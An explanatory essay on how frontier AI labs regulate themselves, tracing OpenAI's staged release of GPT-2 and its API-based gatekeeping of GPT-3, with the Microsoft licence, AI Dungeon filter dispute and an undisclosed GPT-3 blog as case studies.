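# Self-regulation by frontier AI labs, and staged API release as a stand-in for outside rules

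## What do self-regulation and staged release mean for an AI lab?

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A lab's most expensive work produces a file containing a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model and alter it. Self-regulation means that the company, or its industry, writes, applies and enforces the rules on who gets the weights and what people may do with the model. Staged release is one such rule, under which the lab makes a model available in steps, each wider than the last, and looks for harm between steps.

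### What a lab can do with a finished model

The lab can keep the model to itself, though its staff may still use it for research, testing or daily work, which is called internal deployment. It can also keep the weights on its own servers and give outsiders access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software submit text and receive the model's output. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. There are finer gradations of access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the best-known schemes for ordering them all leave the choice to the developer.

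Secrecy also causes problems. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* explains that outside researchers cannot help make a model safe if they cannot study it, and that nobody benefits from a model that is kept secret. Publishing the weights solves both problems, but it also makes the harmful uses available to everyone.

Releasing a model's weights is also the only one of these choices that a lab cannot reverse. Downloaded copies are on other people's machines, where the lab can neither monitor nor delete them. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) says this matters because the giver of information cannot revoke it after a change of mind, and the recipients can pass it on. Recipients can also retrain the model to remove the lab's safeguards. Amazon once deleted copies of *1984* and *Animal Farm* from its customers' Kindles after finding that it had no right to sell them, but it could do so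 only because its own software ran on the devices, and a lab has no such control over downloaded weights.

A lab that offers its model only through an API can cut off one user, block one kind of use, or withdraw access altogether. It can't take back text the model has already produced or ideas in its published papers. Control through an API depends on keeping the model's weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI first hosted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

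### Who writes the rules

A single company can make rules for itself, as OpenAI did when it barred customers from using its model GPT-3 for targeted political advertising. Companies can also share rules across an industry. For example, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include many AI companies, drew up questions for researchers deciding whether to publish. In co-regulation, industry writes or administers the rules and a public body can enforce or replace them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is close to this, since companies helped to draft it and the European Commission may impose common rules if the code proves inadequate. In public regulation, a government makes and enforces the rules itself, as when the United States took export-control action in June 2026 over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models.

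In practice, these arrangements differ in what happens when a rule becomes inconvenient. A company that enforces only its own rule can waive it. The Partnership on AI can bring companies together but cannot make them adopt a policy. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) makes a related distinction about a US executive order under which developers may give the government a short look at a model before release. Such a review lets officials learn about the model, but accountability usually also requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation, and some way to compare conduct with promises. BBB National Programs itself runs self-regulation schemes, so its preference for independent industry bodies deserves some skepticism, but its list of requirements is sound without that preference.

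### What "adequate" could mean

Whether a lab's own rules are adequate depends on which harm they are meant to prevent. A measure that stops an unskilled user may do nothing against an intelligence service. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, sorts the model's potential misusers into low-skilled actors with few resources, moderately skilled programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups, often state-sponsored, with long-term agendas. The report acknowledges that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting the state-sponsored groups. A lab can also cause harm that no user intends, such as through biased outputs, and vetting customers for bad motives does little to prevent it.

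How prudent a lab's restriction looks also depends on the alternative. Almost any restriction looks prudent compared with unrestricted publication, but the same restriction may look weak compared with a public regulator that has inspectors and the power to fine. If no such regulator exists yet, the restriction has to be compared with whatever would actually happen without it.

A lab that sells access to a model has a commercial interest in judging that access safe. Shevlane takes seriously the objection that developers might choose badly and that nobody might be able to hold them to account. He proposes holding the lab's decisions to standards set by governments or independent civil-society bodies. He doubts that publishing the weights would spread power in the relevant sense, because users would be free to use the model but would have no say over how others use it. *On the Opportunities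 and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) more specifically proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide which outsiders get early access. Auditors who depend on the lab for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results, and a board would remove that worry.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given a short opening, it could continue for a page or more. Its best-known sample was a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI estimated that about half of the model's attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The same post listed the abuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, spam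 and phishing. OpenAI therefore published only the smallest version and withheld the larger models, the dataset and the training code.

Fear of misuse was one of OpenAI's motives for holding the model back. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, quotes a senior OpenAI staff member who remembered generating fake news about Theresa May on a laptop in an airport and realising how good the model had become. People had told him not to release it before the US midterm elections of November 2018. He also called the decision symbolic, because AI researchers normally published their models and OpenAI wanted to practise doing otherwise before the stakes rose.

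The February post promised no schedule. Only in May did OpenAI describe its policy as staged release, the gradual release of a family of models of increasing size. Size here means the number of parameters, the individual weights. (OpenAI first gave the two smallest models as 117 and 345 million parameters, and later corrected the figures.)

| Month in 2019 | OpenAI's release | Similar models from others |
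|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | – |
| May | 355 million | Grover: smaller versions public, largest for researchers who ask |
| August | 774 million | Replica with 1.5 billion parameters, by two Brown University students |
| September | – | Salesforce's CTRL, 1.6 billion; the largest Grover |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | – |

The delay is a response to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still change course but does not know what the effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, the technology has spread too far to withdraw. Shevlane reads staged release as an attempt to address both problems at once, by learning about the model's effects faster and spreading it more slowly.

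At OpenAI, Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and no clear sharing of malicious code. They acknowledged that this revealed little about criminal groups or states. Even if nobody misused the smaller model, the larger one could still be harmful, since OpenAI held it back because it was more capable.

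OpenAI reported in its six-month follow-up on GPT-2 that 72% of one group of readers in a partner study at Cornell University found the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. Automatic detectors reached an accuracy in the low to mid-90s percent range, below the 99.9% or more that OpenAI thought a working system would need. OpenAI wrote that these results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the full model less than three months later.

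### The charge of hype

Many researchers saw OpenAI's announcement as advertising. The lab had briefed journalists beforehand, so they saw the large model before other scientists did, and in 2019 it was moving away from non-profit status and raising capital. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, addressed the accusation as early as March. EFF, a digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others took the lab's side. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could be sustained only if researchers considered how people might misuse the models they released.

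Some of this suspicion comes from the method itself. Delaying a model helps only if its dangerous ability isn't already available elsewhere, so the lab has to claim that it has made something new. As Shevlane observes, the field rewards novelty, so a claim of danger is also a claim of achievement. One researcher disputed GPT-2's novelty by joking that it had become dangerous by improving 0.8 points on a standard test of how well a model predicts Wikipedia text. That is a fair point about how gradually the field advances, but small gains on such a test can accompany a large change in how convincing the output looks. Even if OpenAI was seeking hype, that wouldn't change the size of the risk.

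### Replication

OpenAI had admitted in its first post that others could reproduce the model. The methods were public, the training text came from the open web, and Shevlane puts the computing cost at roughly 25,000 to 50,000 dollars. Even this cost was not a great barrier, because Google's cloud division gave researchers free computing time, as models like GPT-2 were good publicity for its chips.

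In June a student in Germany, Connor Leahy, announced that he had replicated the full model and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy talked to him about disinformation and did not quite persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, did. His argument was that GPT-2 itself would probably do little damage, but that labs which wanted to take their time over a release should be able to do so without others undercutting them. Leahy kept his weights private. (They turned out to be worse than he had believed.)

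Several other companies, including Hugging Face, AI21 and NVIDIA, also held back, out of courtesy or fear of bad publicity. On 20 August OpenAI's follow-up reported that nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Two days later the two Brown students released one. They had wanted to study GPT-2, but OpenAI had not given them access. Another team had also found OpenAI's terms of access too narrow and built its own model, Grover, which generates fake news so that defences against it can be studied. Withholding the weights from researchers slowed the spread of GPT-2 but also gave capable people a reason to copy it.

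Shevlane calls the result a partial success because a malicious actor would have had to wait about four to seven months to download something similar to the full model. The delay depended on cost and goodwill rather than any enforceable rule, and by November the replicas were one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full model.

### Why size is a crude lever

Even a longer delay would have had a basic flaw, because model size affects useful and harmful applications alike. GPT-2's early users applied it to correcting grammar, completing code and drafting fiction. A smaller model writes less convincing fake news, but it is also worse at all of these tasks. The fluency that makes a phishing email persuasive also makes a writing assistant useful, so a lab that withholds the fluent model denies it to legitimate users too, and a lab that publishes it also gives it to people who will misuse it.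 Shevlane calls model size "a very imprecise method" of controlling use.

Withholding some other part of the software works no better. Microsoft worried that its chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive replies, so it published the model without the code that turns its predictions into text. Users couldn't get replies from the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. A lab can treat a spammer differently from a novelist only if it knows who is using the model and for what, and can refuse them. It can do neither once the weights are on the user's machine. For GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and offered access through an API.

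## How did OpenAI govern GPT-3 through its API?

Like GPT-2, GPT-3 predicted how a text would continue, but OpenAI made it over 100 times larger, at 175 billion parameters, and trained it on about 50 times as much text. The extra scale let people use it for new tasks by writing a prompt, whereas earlier models usually needed further training for each one. A user could type "Translate English to French", add one English word with its French equivalent, then give a second English word, and GPT-3 would often supply the translation. With the same weights, it could also answer trivia questions, correct grammar and write news stories that readers generally couldn't tell from real ones. The API let OpenAI decide separately whether to allow each of these uses.

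### From a dull paper to a product

OpenAI began by holding back the GPT-3 paper for some months, according to a staff member whom Shevlane interviewed under the pseudonym Cameron. He said that the model had existed for a long time before the paper came out in May 2020. GPT-3's main lesson was that a familiar design gets much better when a lab adds parameters, data and computing power. Some researchers feared that once every lab knew this, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities, would arrive sooner, before anyone had worked out how to make it safe. Concerns about spam and fake news had little to do with the delay. Cameron thought that a delay of months "doesn't really count". OpenAI also tried to avoid attention by not publishing a blog post about the paper, which Cameron described as deliberately big and dull, stuffed with graphs and analysis.

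The API made GPT-3 famous. OpenAI started building the API around January 2020 as an internal tool, because its researchers learned more about their large models when more colleagues could try them. Staff soon realised that the tool might be good enough to sell. OpenAI had taken a billion dollars from Microsoft the year before, so it had some incentive to show that it could earn money. On 11 June 2020 it opened a private beta, an unfinished version for selected customers. By late July early users were posting examples of GPT-3 writing working computer code, and worldwide searches for the model spiked.

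In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights:

- Revenue from the API would help pay for research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large that only big companies could run them, so a hosted service would be more accessible to small businesses than a download.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily. It couldn't predict what people would do with the models, so it preferred to start narrow and widen access over time.

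The point about accessibility was largely correct, though it sounds self-serving. VentureBeat reported at launch that GPT-3 needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory and cost more than $12 million to train. When a volunteer group later published a model with only 2.7 billion parameters, people complained that they couldn't use it. Connor Leahy, who had kept his GPT-2 copy private and had since joined that group, told Shevlane that running GPT-3 would take hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of hardware even if the weights were free. He agreed that in some ways an API is more open than a download that hardly anybody can run.

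It is harder to tell how much OpenAI was motivated by preventing misuse and how much by revenue. Shevlane doesn't claim to know, and he acknowledges that the arrangement may have begun as a business strategy, with protection against misuse as a bonus. A company needs to prevent unauthorized use whether it wants to charge for a model or police it, so the API's design fits either motive.

### What Microsoft got

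On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. The word "exclusively" confused people, because OpenAI's other customers kept their access. OpenAI (2020) said the licence covered Microsoft's products and services and did not affect the API, which had by then received tens of thousands of applications. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020), a reprint from MIT Technology Review, other users could send text to GPT-3 and receive its output, but only Microsoft could see the underlying code and embed, repurpose and modify the model as it pleased. The newsletter Dynamically Typed quotes a Microsoft spokesperson who told The Verge the same thing.

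A start-up that wanted to put GPT-3 into an email program therefore had to explain its plans to OpenAI and could lose its access later. Microsoft could build the same product with direct access to the model. The co-founder of OthersideAI, a start-up that automated email, told Tech Brew that he thought Microsoft would make a competing tool (*Microsoft will exclusively license OpenAI's GPT-3 model*, 2020). Neither company said in its announcement whether Microsoft's products would have to pass the checks that OpenAI applied to everybody else. Microsoft later controlled access to GPT-3 as well. According to *GPT-3 for All*, it offered the model to selected customers of Azure, its cloud computing service, who could use it but not modify it.

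### One chatbot's way through the controls

Shevlane coined the term structured access for arrangements like OpenAI's. The developer lets people use a system at arm's length, limits what they may do with it, and prevents them from altering or copying it to escape those limits. He compares it to a keycard that lets the holder into certain rooms and that the building's owner can cancel. Some biology laboratories already work this way, printing DNA to order and screening the orders to stop anyone from using the service to make a weapon.

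To see how OpenAI's controls worked from the customer's side, suppose that a small company in early 2021 wants to sell Pip, a companion chatbot that will talk to anyone about anything. (Pip is invented, but the rules are OpenAI's.)

Applicants for access to GPT-3 first joined a waiting list, and OpenAI admitted only customers it had approved. It ran a separate programme for academics that prioritised research on fairness and representation. Personal contacts seem to have helped. Shevlane got access after asking somebody at OpenAI for an interview. He also saw one researcher complain on Twitter about being left out and, a day later, thank OpenAI's chief technology officer for letting them in.

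Once admitted, Pip's makers can experiment freely on a small scale, either by typing prompts into a web page called the Playground or by connecting their own software to the API. They need approval before they can launch. Packt's *Going live*, a chapter in a 2021 handbook for developers, explains that OpenAI treated an application as live once more than five people received its output, even if they were all colleagues.

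Before asking for approval, the company reads the usage guidelines. OpenAI considered some applications generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It refused others, such as spam, and judged a middle group case by case, such as writing social media posts. It also refused applications that were political, involved adult content, or dealt with people in sensitive settings such as psychiatry or credit checks. Pip has no fixed purpose, which is a problem. An answer on OpenAI's developer forum, under the heading *Is it allowed if I use the API*, rejected open-ended conversational AI because people might become attached to it, misuse it or ask it for medical or legal advice. Another reason was that an application that passes on whatever its users type gives them the whole model, so they can do everything that OpenAI's other rules are meant to prevent.

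If Pip's makers apply anyway, they reach production review, the check that every application had to pass before going live. OpenAI listed five questions that it asked:

1. Is this a currently supported use case? For Pip, the answer is no.
2. How open-ended is the application? Pip is as open-ended as an application can be.
3. How risky is it? Nobody can say, because the risk depends on where each conversation goes.
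4. How do you plan to address potential misuse? The makers can offer to ban abusive users, but they will usually find out afterwards.
5. Who are the end users? Anyone, including children and people in distress.

OpenAI would almost certainly refuse. But Pip's developer could propose a narrower version, such as one that only answers questions about mathematics, for pupils who log in through their school. OpenAI's documentation indicated that a mathematics chatbot would probably be acceptable, and Shevlane describes how a developer could build one without retraining the model. The software adds each pupil's question to the end of a fixed text containing several examples. In one example, the question is about the long side of a triangle, and the reply gives the answer. In another, the question is who ran as the Democratic candidate in the 1996 US presidential election, and the reply is "Sorry,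 I only answer questions about mathematics." GPT-3 continues the pattern, so it should answer a pupil's question about fractions and decline one about politics. It may not always do so, because it has to generalise from a handful of examples. The developer could add other constraints from OpenAI's list, such as output filters and limits on input length.

OpenAI did not guarantee approval, even for sensible applications. In *Exploring GPT-3*, Tingiris (2021) told developers that OpenAI judged every case individually and that they could only find out whether theirs would be approved by applying. His own example, a program that answered questions from a prepared file, fell into a category that OpenAI called "almost-always approvable". He also noted that the review helped OpenAI plan how much computing capacity the new applications would need.

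After approval, Pip still has a usage quota, which it must apply to raise. Quotas limit how much text a dishonest customer can produce. They also make it harder to train a new model on the outputs of the existing one, which researchers call model stealing, because this works better with more data. Shevlane presumes that OpenAI had similar reasons for having the API show, by default, only the five most likely candidates for each next piece of text. An OpenAI policy employee whom he calls Robin thought that a customer would have to be among OpenAI's largest, and carry out a fairly elaborate deception, to steal the model this way.

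OpenAI also monitors Pip after launch. Staff might ask the developer for a test log-in and try to make the chatbot misbehave. They can also check automatically whether every query starts with a required prompt, so OpenAI can notice if Pip's makers delete the mathematics examples to bring back their companion. OpenAI had to automate most of this work because by March 2021 GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. It built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, including one that looked for political content in case somebody used GPT-3 for election propaganda. It also gave developers a classifier for toxic language. Cameron said OpenAI assumed its developers were "well-intentioned but lazy" and would use a safety tool if it was easy to use and helped their product.

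A classifier can assess the text but not how someone uses it. A paragraph about productivity looks the same whether the customer labels it as computer-written or passes it off as a person's work. One of Shevlane's interviewees thought it would be easy to pose as a researcher studying fake news while using the same account to mass-produce it.

OpenAI's last control was to cut off access. It said it would do this for uses that caused or were meant to cause harm, including harassment, deception and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign), and for applications with too few guardrails against misuse by their users. Packt warned that if developers launched without approval, OpenAI might revoke their key immediately and without warning, and might block their account permanently. OpenAI could do this in minutes, without going to court. A company whose only product ran on GPT-3 would then have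 nothing to sell, because it had no copy of the model.

### Separating uses and revising the rules

Shevlane argues that the API had two advantages over the staged release of GPT-2. One, which he calls risk disaggregation, was that OpenAI could separate the harmful uses of a model from the harmless ones. It could approve the mathematics tutor and refuse the original Pip, even though both ran on the same weights.

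Shevlane also noticed that OpenAI listed more concerns as it became better able to act on them. In its guidelines for GPT-3, OpenAI treated sorting tweets by political sentiment, writing articles to rank highly in search engines, and medical diagnosis as risky. It had not raised these uses in its discussions of GPT-2, although GPT-2 could probably have managed many of the uses flagged later. Shevlane's explanation is that a lab has little reason to list a model's risks in detail if it can only publish or withhold the model. He concedes that GPT-3 was more capable and that OpenAI had had longer to think. Either could account for the longer list, and two models are too few to show which explanation is right.

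In practice, OpenAI could separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones only as precisely as it could write the rules. Cameron gave an example from Shevlane's own use of the model. OpenAI was happy for him to show GPT-3 to friends or quote it in a paper, but would not have wanted him to give a public talk in London while GPT-3 answered questions about Muhammad on the screen behind him. Cameron said it was very hard to write legal terms that allowed the former and forbade the latter.

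Shevlane's other advantage is iteration, meaning that a lab can change its rules as it learns from experience. OpenAI had begun with a small model when it released GPT-2, but it could offer the largest GPT-3 from the start because it could see what customers did and withdraw permissions later. This addresses both halves of the Collingridge dilemma, because OpenAI learned about harms sooner and kept the power to act on them. OpenAI revised its rules often. The change log in its *Usage policies* records revisions in August and November 2021 and three more in the first half of 2022, before OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022.

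OpenAI's rule changes could disrupt developers' work. In a forum thread called *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, one developer complained that OpenAI had changed the rules while his team was halfway through building an application, which was no longer allowed. He called the changes arbitrary and said they made it risky to develop anything with GPT-3. OpenAI also has a reason to hesitate before banning a permitted use once many customers depend on it, because a ban would hurt them and lose OpenAI their business. Shevlane expects that the lab would more often ask customers to alter such a use than shut it down. That may be sensible in most cases, but it means that OpenAI could reverse a permission much more easily in the first month than after two years of sales.

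### The compute moat

These controls would not have mattered if Pip's makers could have downloaded a free equivalent of GPT-3. They would have skipped the waiting list and launched their companion. OpenAI was protected by the compute moat, the delay before rivals can copy a model that takes scarce and costly hardware to train.

The attempt to copy GPT-3 shows how the hardware it required made it hard to reproduce. Leahy had become a leading member of EleutherAI, a loose collective of volunteer researchers, and now thought that researchers without much money needed to study the inside of GPT-3 because later models might be very dangerous. He told Shevlane that building GPT-2 had been a matter of plugging the parts together, since the model generally fitted on a single graphics processor, the kind of chip that labs use for training. GPT-3 was so large that engineers had to split it across many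 machines. Five to ten good engineers could manage that, but getting enough hardware was harder. Google's free computing scheme for researchers couldn't supply enough, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin mining company moving into cloud computing, offered to let EleutherAI train on its processors if the group helped choose and test them. A global chip shortage delayed the delivery.

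EleutherAI published a model with 6 billion parameters in the summer of 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. GPT-3 was still nearly nine times larger, about two years after OpenAI had trained it. Full-size copies of GPT-2, by contrast, had appeared within months. Cameron, an insider, had called the moat around GPT-3 "tiny" and given it a year at best. It lasted longer, partly by luck, because a chip shortage helped preserve it.

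Rich companies could afford to train models like GPT-3. Microsoft and NVIDIA trained one together, and DeepMind, Huawei and a South Korean company trained their own, but they all kept them private. Two smaller firms, Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel, sold access through APIs with guidelines much like OpenAI's. In many places where AI21's terms of use mentioned the company's own name, the link led to OpenAI's charter, so the drafters had fairly clearly consulted OpenAI's documents. Shevlane points out that OpenAI's approach could work even if other labs had such models, as long as they all restricted them. A single open release, or a rival that sold access without checks, would have undone the arrangement, and Robin worried that unchecked access would appeal most to customers "on the low end of the ethical scale". OpenAI had no authority to stop another lab from offering it, though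 a government with jurisdiction over that lab could at least try.

Restricting access to GPT-3 through the API also didn't protect the idea behind it. Leahy claimed that 99.9% of the damage was done when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed everyone that making models bigger worked. He can't have measured that, but several Chinese research groups later built similar models. The API let OpenAI control how people used GPT-3, but it did nothing to slow the race to build larger models, which had been the reason for delaying the paper.

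### How the API compares with a regulator

OpenAI made rules, licensed applications and punished offenders, which raises the question of whether it was doing a regulator's job. The table compares what OpenAI did up to late 2021 with what a public regulator typically does.

| Function | OpenAI with the GPT-3 API | A typical public regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | Wrote the guidelines and changed them when it chose | Consults, and must stay within powers set by law |
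| Licensing | Reviewed each application; Microsoft had a separate deal | Applies published criteria to every applicant |
| Inspection | Could monitor all use of the API and test applications | Sees less, but can inspect the developer too |
| Sanctions | Could cut off access at once; no power to fine | Can fine or prosecute, after a set procedure |
| Public reporting | Published its rules; had no duty to report refusals or terminations | Reports to a legislature or the public |
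| Appeal | Developers could ask OpenAI to reconsider | A court or tribunal can overturn decisions |
| Independence | Earned money from the customers it approved | Has no stake in sales, though industry may influence it |

Compared with a regulator, OpenAI does best on inspection. Few regulators can monitor every use of a product as it happens, and fewer can stop one the same day. OpenAI does worst on protecting other people from its own mistakes. A developer it refused could object on the company's forum, but OpenAI made the rule, applied it and would decide whether to reconsider. When OpenAI ended the waiting list, IT Pro asked how the company would now police the API and whether it would still review each project, but had received no answer by the time it published *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*.

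OpenAI's controls applied only to its customers. Nobody reviewed its decision to train GPT-3, to sell it, or to give Microsoft the code. Outside researchers could provide some scrutiny, and within months of the launch more than 15 universities had people on the platform. But Robin told Shevlane that they couldn't change the model's weights, remove layers or look at its internal activity, though he thought this mattered less in practice than it sounded. An inspector with legal powers could have demanded the training data, but these researchers could not. BigScience, a project that brought together researchers from many institutions to build an open alternative, complained that without that data they could not answer many important questions about the model's limitations and biases.

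Cameron told Shevlane that nobody should want small companies to decide what people may do with technology, but that OpenAI more or less had to "in the absence of any decent regulatory regime or norms". This is a good argument for having rules once the product was on sale, because without a regulator, dropping the guidelines would have left Pip's users with no protection. It is a weaker argument for the sale itself, because OpenAI could have waited to put GPT-3 on the market. It also does not show that OpenAI's rules were an adequate substitute for public regulation.

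### Why an API might help a real regulator

Shevlane makes the more ambitious claim that governments will find AI easier to regulate if labs keep their most powerful models behind APIs. Governments usually build on controls that already exist. For example, they ban the sale of alcohol to children by placing a duty on shopkeepers, who can see who is buying. A lab with an API is in a similar position. If a government wants to forbid the use of AI for disinformation campaigns, it can require the lab to refuse customers who run them, and then check whether the lab complies.

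His main example is the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which placed duties on the "provider" of an AI system, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, in order to sell it or put it into service. If a research group trains a language model and publishes the weights, and a company then adapts the model for a product, the draft's rules on training data ought to cover the group's work. But the group is not a provider, since it never meant to put the model into service, and the company is a provider but did not choose the original data, so nobody is clearly responsible for that data. (The final Act narrowed this gap by adding duties for developers of general-purpose models.) If the group instead offers its model through an API, it can limit access to other researchers and stay outside the rules, or it can let companies build on the model and accept the duties of a provider.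 An API also makes enforcement much easier, because a regulator could check that OpenAI was refusing a prohibited use instead of searching the market for thousands of small firms that might be engaged in it.

The argument is persuasive about convenience, but like OpenAI's own controls, it depends on no equivalent model being free to download. If one is, the people a regulator most wants to stop will use it. The argument also works best for the government of the country where the lab operates. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in about 150 countries, most of which had little practical power over a company in San Francisco. Governments also still have to act. The API made OpenAI easier to regulate from 2020 onwards, but during the years of production review OpenAI was still enforcing rules it had written itself.

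### Power, legitimacy and money

The Microsoft licence made the concentration of power obvious. GeekWire reported that only Microsoft would get GPT-3's code and the advances behind it. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, tweeted that this seemed "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI’s GPT-3*.

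Shevlane answers the general objection that controlled access concentrates power by arguing that giving everyone a technology does not give everyone equal power. If handcuffs became widely available, the police would still be the ones making arrests. If software for monitoring workers became free, employers would install it, and employees could not use it on their bosses. A lab that controls access can at least refuse a government that wants AI for political repression. He is probably right that open release would not cure the concentration of power. But his reply does not answer the objection in the case of the Microsoft licence, which gave one very large company more freedom than anyone else had, with no publicly stated limits.

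Another objection is that nobody had chosen OpenAI to decide whether a chatbot may discuss politics or flirt with its users. In the thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, somebody answered the complaint about changing rules by listing the risks in OpenAI's documentation, which included false medical information, distress and incitement to violence. A developer replied that a game character could hardly mislead anyone with false information, and that none of the listed risks explained the rule against "non-platonic" replies, which the developer thought protected OpenAI from bad publicity rather than anyone from harm. Another developer in the thread had built a general-knowledge chatbot without content filters and was shocked when it repeatedly said that racist words were not racist. So OpenAI had real grounds for restricting chatbots, even if it also cared about its image, but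 that doesn't settle who should set the restrictions. Shevlane suggests a central platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to make standard decisions about access. Such a platform would answer the objection better than showing that OpenAI had good reasons, but nobody had built one for GPT-3.

The commercial objection is that OpenAI earned more when it approved more uses of the API. Late in 2020 several of its safety researchers left to start their own organisation. They did not criticise OpenAI in public, but many onlookers inferred that they had left because commercial incentives conflicted with safety, and usually cited the API as an example. Shevlane replies that selling a model and policing its use go together, since both require the lab to control who has access. Other labs also saw from OpenAI's success that they could make money without publishing their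 weights, which gave them a reason to offer their own models only through an API.

Keeping the weights private serves both OpenAI's commercial interest and the goal of preventing harm. Stopping conspicuous abuse probably does too, because a scandal is bad for sales. The two conflict when a customer pays well and the harm is spread thinly over many people or is hard to trace to GPT-3. OpenAI would then have to turn down the money on its own judgement, and no outsider could see whether it had.

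## Did the GPT-3 gate work, and what justified opening it?

The public knows about the misuse of GPT-3 mainly from two episodes that made the news and one OpenAI blog post. That is little evidence for a model that, VentureBeat reported, was producing 4.5 billion words a day in more than 300 applications by March 2021. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours covers 120,000 words, so OpenAI would have needed 37,500 full-time readers to check everything. If just one word in 10,000 belonged to a text that broke the rules, that would be 450,000 words a day.

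### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game made by Latitude, a start-up in Utah. The player types what a character does, and a language model continues the story. Latitude first used an older OpenAI model, then added a GPT-3 version for paying subscribers in July 2020. Players could type anything, so the game was nearly as open-ended as Pip, the imaginary chatbot that OpenAI would have refused. The game also let people use GPT-3 without an OpenAI account. Shevlane mentions a programmer who talked to a character in the game to test whether GPT-3 could tell balanced brackets from unbalanced ones.

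Accounts differ on who first noticed the problem. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, a new monitoring system revealed that some players were typing words that made the game produce sexual stories about children, and OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and then approached OpenAI itself. The difference matters because only the first account credits the monitoring with the discovery. Either way, GPT-3 had been in the game for about half a year or longer by then.

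Latitude says that OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit this material and gave it the choice of building its own filter very quickly or adopting OpenAI's filters, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude believed OpenAI might shut it down, so it rushed out its own filter.

Latitude began testing the filter on 26 April without telling its players, Utah Business reported, and issued a statement the next day. Players soon found that it blocked harmless sentences, such as TechSpot's example "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", which presumably failed because it combines a child's age with a phrase that can be sexual. The system also banned some players automatically and by mistake. To stay within OpenAI's policy, Latitude had people read players' private stories, which angered players further. A pseudonymous researcher who had looked at the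 game's stored text estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit, according to Vice.

Some players hadn't asked for the offending text. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model. Latitude removed it and trained a new version, then found that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data too. So the game kept generating forbidden content in players' stories, and Latitude banned some players for passages the model had written.

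In August 2021 OpenAI and Latitude settled on a compromise. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send it to Latitude's own, slower models instead of blocking it. Latitude kept its ban on sexual content about children and stopped reading private stories. The compromise kept the other material OpenAI didn't want off its servers, but players could still get much of it from Latitude's models.

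OpenAI got Latitude to act quickly because it could switch the game off, which counts in the gate's favour. But OpenAI had let a very open-ended application run for months, and much of the burden of the correction fell on players who had done nothing wrong.

### Liam Porr's blog

Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, misled his readers in a way that no filter would have caught. In the summer of 2020, while still on OpenAI's waiting list, he got access to GPT-3 through a PhD student, according to Ubergizmo (2020). He used it to write blog posts about productivity and self-help without disclosing it. One post reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Business Insider's *A fake blog written by AI shot to the top* (2020) reported that several people subscribed believing a person was writing the posts.

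Journalists made much of Porr's GPT-3 blog. TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) objected that they had treated popularity on Hacker News as a measure of how well GPT-3 could fool people, and had misled readers about its abilities. The objection is fair, because people can vote for a post after reading only the headline, and Porr had steered the model towards subjects that suited it. He told Shevlane that he wanted to quantify writing ability, which is otherwise hard to measure. Shevlane calls the blog a kind of evaluation of GPT-3, though one OpenAI did not want.

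Within about two months of the launch, Porr, whom OpenAI had not admitted, was using its model to publish text that readers took for a person's work. For judging the gate, that matters more than the quality of the posts. The public found out because Porr talked to a reporter, whereas someone selling something or working for a government would have kept quiet.

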